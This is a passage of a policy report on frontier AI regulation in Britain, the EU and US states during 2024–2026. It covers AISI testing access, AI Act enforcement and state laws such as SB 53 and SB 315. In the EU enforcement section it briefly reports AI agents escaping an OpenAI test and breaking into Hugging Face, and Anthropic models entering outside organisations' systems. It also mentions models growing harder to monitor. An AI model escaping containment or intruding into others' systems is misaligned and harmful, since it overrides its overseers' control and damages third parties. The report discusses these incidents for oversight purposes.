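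Access also gave Britain early notice. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, which it kept from the public for fear that the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, and it published findings six days after the announcement. In June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and a later model, Fable, before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

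It is harder to tell how much the testing has made models safer. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release and note that ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. Evaluators abroad also use Inspect, AISI's free software for running tests. But AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and neither this article nor The Star's profile mentions a release that a developer delayed on AISI's advice. Companies probably fix the faults that are easy to fix. AISI can't make them fix the rest, and it can't stop a release. The companies also don't tell it how they trained their models.

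The public learns only some of what AISI finds, because the institute shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. In March 2026 an MP asked what the government knew about the institute's assessment of Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government gives no running commentary on which models it is testing or can access, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary answers. There are good reasons to keep a recipe for anthrax secret, but secrecy about which models the institute has tested is harder to defend, because it lets a developer refuse testing without the public noticing.

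Even Parliament has had trouble getting answers from the institute. Liam Byrne chairs the Commons committee that was then gathering evidence on AI. In a letter to the institute's director, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, he complained that a request to meet had gone unconfirmed for almost two months (Byrne, 2026).

### From safety to security

Bletchley was the first of a series of summits. At the second, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks explaining how they assess and limit severe risks. Whittlestone cited the third, in Paris in February 2025, as evidence that interest in safety had faded. Britain and the United States both declined to sign its closing declaration. Three days later the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute.

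The institute's work changed less than its new name suggested, though the renaming looked like part of the same retreat. Peter Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, wrote in a letter to MPs that the institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and leave bias and freedom of speech to others. He added a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office and told the institute to test open models as well as closed ones. He also wrote that the danger might come from the models themselves and not only from the people who misuse them.

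People who wanted the institute to study discrimination lost out, but the work on catastrophic risks survived and gained allies in the defence and intelligence establishment who would object if a minister tried to close the institute. This was close to Whittlestone's advice to offer governments safety measures they would want for other reasons. AISI outlasted the Conservative government that founded it and has operated under Labour's Keir Starmer and his successor, Andy Burnham, who took office in July 2026.

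The summits also produced a scientific review, the International AI Safety Report, which Britain commissioned at Bletchley. Kyle told MPs that AISI hosted its secretariat. An interim version was ready for Seoul and the full report came out just before Paris, so the research continued even as the politics of the summits shifted.

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but two years later the government had still not introduced a bill. In April 2026 an MP asked about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan answered that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use, while AISI built up evidence about the risks, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Regulation at the point of use may suit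 a hospital's diagnostic software, but it comes too late for a model that can attack a network during testing, before it has any users.

### The loss of access in September 2026

In August 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had misbehaved in tests, Narayan told Reuters that the government would consider legislation if voluntary arrangements no longer protected the public. IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow If Tech Giants Fail Voluntary Safety* reports that he also said Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies.

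Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without giving it to AISI first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* notes that this had not happened with any earlier Anthropic model. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to submit the model, although similar American organisations had it, and that British officials feared a wider protectionist shift. A government spokesperson said AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before.

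On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that an American official said Washington wanted time to secure its own systems first, and that this was its policy for "every new frontier model".

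Anthropic said in its launch announcement that only a set of American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 and that it was working with the American government to widen access at home and abroad as soon as possible. According to a Greek article, enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, the company declined to comment on Politico's story. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee and wrote that the institute kept strong relationships with all the leading developers and could still test models that marked a jump in capability across the industry. The announcement suggests that Anthropic was following the American government's wishes, but it leaves open whether the company would have shared the model if it had been free to choose.

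Narayan lobbied for the decision to be reversed, and on 12 October he announced that AISI would again test the latest models before release. He also credited a meeting between King Charles and technology executives, which brought ministers and the companies together. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access, starting from Politico's report. By 12 October, Mythos 5.1 had been available to customers for almost six weeks, so it was too late for a test to prevent its release. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

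### Whether Britain needs a statute

Narayan said in the same October speech that the government would "legislate wherever necessary", Tech.eu reports. In August he had said that legislation would depend on the voluntary system failing. Losing access to one of the world's most dangerous models looks like such a failure, but the government responded by negotiating. It has never said what would be bad enough to require a law, so companies have little reason to fear one.

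In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called the existing law "patchy and confused". It asked for a law covering AI from development to use, an independent oversight body and a statutory basis for AISI, according to a legal briefing in Mondaq. OpenAI had also called for AI-specific rules in Britain with AISI at the centre. Without a draft bill, nobody can tell whether such rules would restrain OpenAI or serve its interests.

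A Labour MP, Alex Sobel, went further with a bill to ban the development and use of superintelligence. It would also let the government monitor and restrict steps towards it, and commit Britain to seeking a worldwide ban. The Commons scheduled the second reading for 13 November, but according to another briefing in Mondaq, the bill would probably make little progress without government support. Sobel defines superintelligence as an AI system capable of causing serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom. This avoids an argument about what intelligence is, but a model that is only good at hacking might meet the definition. Yudkowsky and Soares use the word for something far more capable.

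The most detailed proposal came on 18 November, in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Byrne's committee listed ten gaps in British safeguards, including that the state has no legal power to access models, that companies do not have to report incidents, and that nobody can halt a deployment. The committee wanted a bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from AISI. According to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, this regulator could demand independent checks of a company's safety claims, pause risky training, and delay or forbid a release. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, and AISI would supply the technical evidence.

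Supporters of the voluntary system can reply that it has got Britain more than a law would. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and a company that resents an inspector can hand over the minimum through its lawyers. Engineers have more reason to show AISI a fault if they expect it to help them fix it. A statute might also lock in tests that AISI now changes whenever the models change. The government also hopes to attract AI investment and thinks heavier rules would discourage it.

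The committee's plan partly addresses this by separating the tester from the enforcer. Companies would still know that a fault found by AISI could reach the regulator, so they would probably be somewhat less candid. But under the voluntary system, the developer decides when it and AISI disagree about whether a model is safe. Companies told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but they use different thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them.

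The loss of access in September is only limited evidence that Britain needs a statute. A law that made testing a condition of selling a model in Britain would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations. A broader law could have subjected Anthropic to conflicting demands from the British and American governments, and the American government has much more power over the company. A legal duty might still have helped, because the White House had only made a request, which a company can more easily refuse when the law requires something else.

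British law would do more in other areas. It could require companies that operate in the country to report incidents and protect whistleblowers. It would also apply directly to Google DeepMind, because the company is based in London. The European Union has already made some duties binding, so Britain would not be the first to do so.

By the end of November the government was more worried but had still not proposed a law on frontier models. AISI's directors warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that AI might soon improve itself without human involvement. They wrote that existing safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls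 for global action*, the directors were highly uncertain but believed that AI's abilities could outrun people's capacity to control it. Burnham repeated the warning to MPs on 30 November. The week before, an apparently AI-assisted cyberattack had forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline.

AISI, which an earlier prime minister had founded to understand AI, was now influencing what Burnham said about it. He announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, and said he would seek an agreement on human control of AI when Britain led the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* also lists £500 million from the autumn Budget for testing frontier AI and for cyber defences. According to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, the Budget gave AISI an extra £120 million. That is almost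 two years' spending at its earlier rate. The government is also putting £1.6 billion into British AI companies and hardware, and some of that money could speed up the development of the technology AISI was set up to watch.

The institute will probably last, because it has money, powerful allies in the state and a prime minister who relies on its advice. Its access to models looks much less secure. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and to work with AISI, as Sunak did three years earlier. The next King's Speech, in which the government sets out its bills for a new session, will not come before late 2027, so the law that Byrne's committee wants is at least a year away.

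## The European Union: a binding law, then delay

British officials need developers' permission to test frontier models, whereas European Union law requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them and answer officials' questions. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine developers that refuse. That summer the EU also postponed many of its other AI rules by a year or more, after companies and several governments complained that regulation was holding Europe back.

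### How frontier models got into the AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft treated AI much as the EU treats toys or lifts, with rules that depended on what a system was for. It would ban a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set strict conditions for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. It had no rules for models that can do many different tasks.

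That was a serious gap. Suppose a thousand companies build products on one developer's model, and the model can help someone design a pathogen. None of those companies caused the problem or can fix it, and the developer has not put the model to any particular use that the law covers.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Six days later the national governments agreed on their position on the Act and put off most decisions about general-purpose AI. By June 2023 the technology was widely known, and the European Parliament voted to make developers identify and reduce foreseeable risks from their models, whatever customers used them for.

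The EU could respond this quickly because it already had a bill. Britain's government was at least as worried in 2023, but it would have had to draft one from scratch. Kingdon's theory holds that a policy window needs a ready proposal, and it hardly mattered that officials had written the EU's proposal for other kinds of AI.

In November 2023, with a few weeks of negotiation left, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper opposing binding rules for the models themselves. They wanted developers to regulate themselves through codes of conduct, at first without penalties. France's Mistral, a start-up founded that spring, and Germany's Aleph Alpha both lobbied against the rules. Mistral had help from Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become its adviser and a shareholder.

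The Parliament's negotiators insisted on covering the models, and the two sides reached a compromise in December. The compromise gives every developer of a general-purpose model fairly light duties on documentation and copyright, and adds safety duties for developers of the most powerful models. Days after the deal, President Emmanuel Macron complained that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer invented. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which annoyed members of the Parliament who had heard Mistral praised as Europe's alternative to the American giants.

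Olson's theory predicts the lobbying, since a few firms had a great deal at stake. The governments' support for those firms points to a further obstacle, because a state with a promising developer of its own has an extra reason to resist safety rules.

### Which models the safety duties cover

The safety duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly those that are among the most capable and could do harm that spreads widely through the EU. Nobody can measure this risk directly, so the Act presumes it for any model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Ten thousand chips that each manage 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would pass the threshold in about 29 days. The developer then has two weeks to notify the Commission. The developer can argue that its model does not pose such a risk, and the Commission can also designate a model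 that falls below the threshold.

Computing power is a convenient test because a developer can estimate it before training starts, but it is a rough measure of danger and gets worse with time. Peter Barnett cited estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls at least threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that took 10^25 operations when the Act came into force in August 2024 would take about a ninth as many two years later, so an equally capable model could escape the presumption. The Commission would then have to notice the model and designate it. A panel of independent scientists can prompt it by issuing an alert, which needs a simple majority, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

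Developers must test these models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from cyberattack. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that an open licence does not free a developer from these duties.

The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright cover all general-purpose models, and its chapter on safety and security covers those with systemic risk. Developers who follow that chapter always examine four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. Before release they send the Commission a report explaining why they consider the remaining risk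 acceptable, and they normally have outside experts evaluate the model. But each developer decides how much risk is acceptable, so two companies could get the same test result and make opposite decisions.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but it is the simplest way to show compliance with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, and so did Mistral, which had fought the rules two years earlier. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta did not sign, citing legal uncertainty, and none of the main Chinese developers were on the first list of signatories. The Act still applies to any of these companies that offer models in Europe, whether or not they signed, so Meta has to satisfy the Commission in some other way.

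### What has to happen before a fine

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Providers of models on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

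If the Commission suspects that this developer never properly assessed its model's risks, it would normally start by asking for documents. If the answers were inadequate, it could evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) allows it to demand the source code, the weights, access to the machines that host the model, and a way to inspect and change the system's state during use. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators were doing. When it chooses experts, it must consider any contract they have had with a developer in at least the past twelve months.

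To impose a fine, the Commission would have to open proceedings, send the developer its preliminary findings, let it see the file, and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing. The Commission would also have to show that the developer had broken the rules intentionally or negligently. The amount would depend on how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The developer could ask the EU's Court of Justice to reduce or cancel the fine.

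All this could take years. In a competition case with similar steps, the Commission opened proceedings over Google's shopping service in 2010, fined the company in 2017 and won the final appeal in 2024. A model released at the start of such a case would be obsolete long before the end.

The Commission can also keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings, if it provisionally finds a breach and there is an urgent risk of serious harm. A developer might fear this more than the fine. If, for example, a fifth of the €20 billion came from Europe, the developer would earn about €77 million a week there, and eight weeks off the market would cost more than the maximum fine. But developers don't need permission to release a model, so the Commission has to spot the danger and act in time.

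### What the Omnibus postponed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) sets out the new timetable, which did not change the duties of frontier developers.

| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit, policing and critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
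| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, toys and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The Omnibus also added a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on selling or using AI systems in the EU that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to 7 per cent of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

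Pressure for delay had been building since at least July 2025, when the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause that would also cover general-purpose models. The Commission refused at first, then proposed the Omnibus that November. Supporters of the delay argued that Europe was already far behind the United States and China, and that its companies could not afford to spend money on lawyers while their rivals spent it on engineers.

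They also pointed out that the technical standards explaining how to comply were late, as were many of the national authorities that would enforce the rules. The Omnibus gives these delays as the reason for postponement. Without that guidance, a large bank can pay consultants to guess what a regulator will want, but a start-up with ten employees may drop the product.

More than a hundred civil-society groups opposed the Commission's package and called it a rollback of digital rights. The competitiveness argument is weaker than it sounds, because the high-risk rules had never applied and American companies selling in Europe would have had to follow them too. Fear of future rules may have put off some investors, but it cannot explain much of Europe's gap with the United States, a great deal of which comes from American capital and computing power. The practical argument is better, but it justifies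 waiting until the standards are ready, and the Omnibus sets fixed dates whether or not they are.

The delay also has a lasting effect. The Act applies to a high-risk system that goes on the market before the new date only if the system's design later changes significantly, although separate rules cover systems meant for public authorities. A company that starts selling a recruitment tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it for years without meeting the requirements.

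Most of the postponed rules concern unfair treatment of individuals, which matters to people such as rejected job applicants but has little to do with catastrophe. Critical infrastructure is the main exception, since a faulty AI system in a power grid could cause severe harm. Legislators probably found it easier to keep the frontier rules because those rules cover only a few rich companies, most of them American. Postponing them would have done little for the European manufacturers and banks that wanted relief.

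### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information in the last full week of August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said about ten companies with the most advanced models were asked about safety and about twenty others were asked about copyright and training data. OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko*. The safety questions covered how companies protect their models, use outside evaluators and monitor models after release.

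The legal force of these requests is not entirely clear. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* calls them legally binding. But Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that they were titled "Simple request for information", a term that elsewhere in EU law means a company may decline to answer. The AI Act does allow fines for developers that ignore a request about a general-purpose model. Every company replied, Virkkunen told Diário de Notícias in November (*Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*), so the question was not tested.

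The AI Office faced its first hard case that summer. In July AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped from an OpenAI test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three outside organisations during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office judged the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

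On 6 November the Commission sent the two companies further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which of them affected Europe, which models caused them and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

The companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some from the press. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she adds that companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. Developers cannot report incidents they have missed, even when the law requires them to report. But the law did give the Commission grounds to demand a full account from both companies, whereas Britain could only have requested one.

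A dispute over the law's scope could still limit what the Commission does with the answers. The AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers say this exemption covers the summer's incidents. A Commission official told reporters that the Act does not apply during testing but does apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. This broad reading could lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

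Even if the official is right, the Act would apply only after a developer had lost control of its model. The most dangerous period may come earlier, when a developer is testing a powerful model that nobody outside the company knows about. A developer that kept such a model for its own use, or offered it only to American customers, could also argue that it had never put the model on the European market.

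The AI Office may lack the staff to use its powers. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Office's evaluation unit has 36 people. Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, that 40 of the Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. AISI, which has no power to compel anyone, has more than 100 technical staff. The AI Office can hire outside experts and consult the scientific panel, which held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control and AI systems that improve themselves. But outside experts and the panel are not good substitutes for permanent staff who can judge the quality of a developer's evaluation.

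Three research and advocacy groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, raised this problem in an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk describes. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked for enough capacity to check those claims, including how much computing power a developer used. They also wanted the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. By early December the Commission had not announced formal proceedings against any frontier developer. Virkkunen told ECO that an investigation was still only a possible next step, although some news reports called the Commission's inquiries an investigation.

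After four months, it is too early to call this a failure, since regulators naturally ask questions before they impose penalties. But the Commission has already been slower than the technology it supervises. The July break-ins came to light within weeks, and in November the Commission was still asking how many there had been.

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen also tried persuasion. In her annual speech on 16 September, she backed calls from the heads of leading American companies to slow development of the most powerful models. She promised to invite the main developers to discuss how the EU could support them, according to Business Standard's *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026). By early December, there was no public sign that the meeting had taken place.

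European leaders were at least as interested in catching up. At an informal summit in Dublin, they heard from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who warns about the dangers of AI, and Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral. They mainly discussed how to keep pace with the United States and China, according to cash.ch's *Von der Leyen*. The EU is raising about €30 billion for seven large computing centres, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. Virkkunen told TVN24 that the most important thing was to speed up work on Europe's own models. If the money produces a European frontier developer, more governments will have the kind of interest that France and Germany had in 2023.

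The frontier rules will be hard to repeal, because the Commission would have to propose a repeal and both the Parliament and a large majority of governments would have to agree. Enforcement is much more exposed to politics. The Commission can leave a question unanswered or a case unopened without changing the law, and the American government has threatened tariffs over European rules for technology companies. A decision on whether to fine OpenAI or Anthropic would test the Commission's willingness to risk those tariffs.

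## The American states: a vetoed bill and the laws that followed

The United States has no federal law like the EU's AI Act, so some state legislatures have written their own rules for frontier models. California's legislature tried first, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed its bill in September 2024. Two years later, California, New York and Illinois all had laws on frontier models. These laws kept many of the vetoed bill's reporting duties but almost none of its powers to stop a developer.

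### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. It covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and cost more than $100 million.

AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would have required a developer, before training a model, to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol precise enough for an outsider to check. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The bill would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. An independent auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every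 year, and the developer would have had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. Data centres would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill.

Michigan Public (2024) reported that the bill would have made companies legally liable for harm caused by their models, though the liability was narrower than this suggests. Developers would have had to take reasonable care, and the attorney general could have sued those that broke the rules. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 per cent for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximum penalties would have been $100 million and $300 million. The attorney general could also have asked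 a court for an order against the developer, which might have stopped a release before anyone was hurt.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. OpenAI wanted the federal government to set the rules. Meta and many academics objected that the bill would have required developers to take care that altered copies of their models did no serious harm, even though a developer who publishes a model's weights cannot control what others do with them. Legislators had partly met this objection by limiting the shutdown requirement to copies the developer controlled. The rest of the objection is a poor argument against the bill, because a developer that cannot recall a dangerous model has more reason to be careful about publishing it. Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk supported the bill.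 Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, and wrote that the state might need to act alone if Congress did nothing. He objected mainly that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, regardless of whether anyone was using the model in a high-risk setting.

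The first objection is true, but a rule that misses some dangerous models can still be worth having for the ones it covers, and a legislature can add the others later. The second objection has the same weakness as the British government's plan to regulate AI at the point of use, because regulation at that point comes too late for a model that is dangerous before anyone adopts it.

### What survived in SB 53

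The bill's three sponsors promised on the day of the veto to keep working on legislation (*Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024). Two of them, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, later sponsored the bill's successor.

Newsom gave them an opening by asking a group of academics for advice. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group's final report, published in June 2025, strongly emphasized transparency and reporting. The next month Wiener added safety disclosure requirements to SB 53, a bill he had introduced in January. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that he may have taken the report as a green light. The report also made a second veto awkward, since Newsom would have had to reject the advice of experts he had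 chosen.

Legislators scaled back the bill as they amended it. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), they removed independent audits that would have begun in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They raised the revenue at which a company counts as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed protections for contractors who report dangers, and let developers withhold from the public their risk assessments of models they use internally. Anthropic supported the bill. The committee still listed the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which both represent technology companies, as opponents, but noted that some groups may not have had time to react to the latest changes.

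Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It has the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the bill he rejected, and most of its duties fall only on the richest companies. He therefore cannot have thought it unacceptable to select models by size. More likely, he or the companies he listened to objected to what SB 1047 would have required of developers.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the final text. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it identifies dangerous capabilities, what it does about them and how it protects unreleased weights. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model and say how far outsiders took part in them. Employees who work on these risks can report a serious danger to the attorney general, and the company may not punish them for it.

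The developer also sends regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally to the Office of Emergency Services, an agency that mostly deals with fires and earthquakes. This gives California some information about unreleased models, over which the EU's powers are in dispute. But the law gives the agency no right to examine the models.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that five to eight companies count as large developers. The revenue test could miss an important newcomer. A company that had raised $10 billion and trained a frontier model but did not yet have much revenue would have to report incidents and publish basic facts about the model, though it would not need a safety framework.

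### New York, Illinois and the return of audits

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. State Assembly member Alex Bores co-wrote the bill, and his later run for Congress drew heavy spending from both sides of the dispute over AI. Like SB 1047, the bill would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) also lists an annual independent audit among the bill's requirements.

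Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators agreed to amend it. She objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to a conflict between the technology industry's pressure and the sponsors' desire for stronger rules. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version has no audits, no whistleblower protections and lower fines.

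The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* is close to California's law but stricter in places. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, where California allows 15 days. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to run the scheme and makes large developers pay for it. A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York until it has filed a statement naming its owners and the people officials should contact. The statement does not cover whether the model is safe, so this requirement is only a little like a licence.

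Illinois brought back the audit requirement with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 after the state House passed it 110 to 0, according to Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315*. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe it as the third state law of its kind and a significant step beyond the other two, because a large developer must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance every year. Incident reports go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* puts the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

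Legislators in California and New York gave up mandatory audits to get their bills enacted, but within a year Illinois adopted them with no votes against in its lower house. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documents that developers write about themselves to independent verification. The audits will still have a serious limit, because they test compliance. A developer whose framework lets it release a model after weak tests can pass an honest audit by running those tests.

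In California, Newsom signed two more bills on 9 September 2026. SB 813 sets up a way for independent organisations to assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, CIO Dive reports. Senator Jerry McNerney's office calls SB 813 a voluntary framework and says it puts into law one of the main recommendations of Newsom's expert group. California thus followed the group's advice on disclosure in 2025 and on outside evaluation a year later, but because the evaluation is voluntary, a developer that expects to fail can avoid it. The two laws may still help Illinois, which will need competent auditors for its audits by 2028.

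The main terms of the vetoed bill and its successors are as follows.

| | SB 1047, California | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois | SB 813 and AB 1405, California |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | As in SB 53 | Large developers, with revenue above $500 million | AI auditors and assessors, and developers that choose to use them |
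| Disclosure | Safety protocol and audit report | Safety framework and a report on each new model; internal risks to officials only | As in SB 53, plus a statement of ownership | Safety framework; internal risks to officials only | No new duty on developers |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours in urgent cases | None |
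| Audits | Every year from 2026 | None | None | Every year from 2028 | Voluntary |
| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of the cost of training compute, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | None for declining an assessment |
| Date | Vetoed 29 September 2024 | In force since January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | In force from 1 January 2027, audits a year later | SB 813 in force from 1 January 2027 |

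### Whether disclosure lowers the risk

Publishing information can change how companies behave. The usual example is a 1986 federal law that required American factories to report the toxic chemicals they released. Reported releases fell by more than 40 per cent in about a decade, although some of the fall may have come from changes in how factories counted. Neighbours and newspapers could compare one plant's tonnage with another's. Safety frameworks have no common measure like this, and few readers can tell a demanding framework from a lax one.

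The state laws inform the public and also turn a company's promises into obligations. SB 53 notes that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. Now a developer that breaks its framework, or makes a materially false statement about following it, can face a penalty. That should make it harder for a company to quietly drop an expensive precaution when a rival is about to overtake it.

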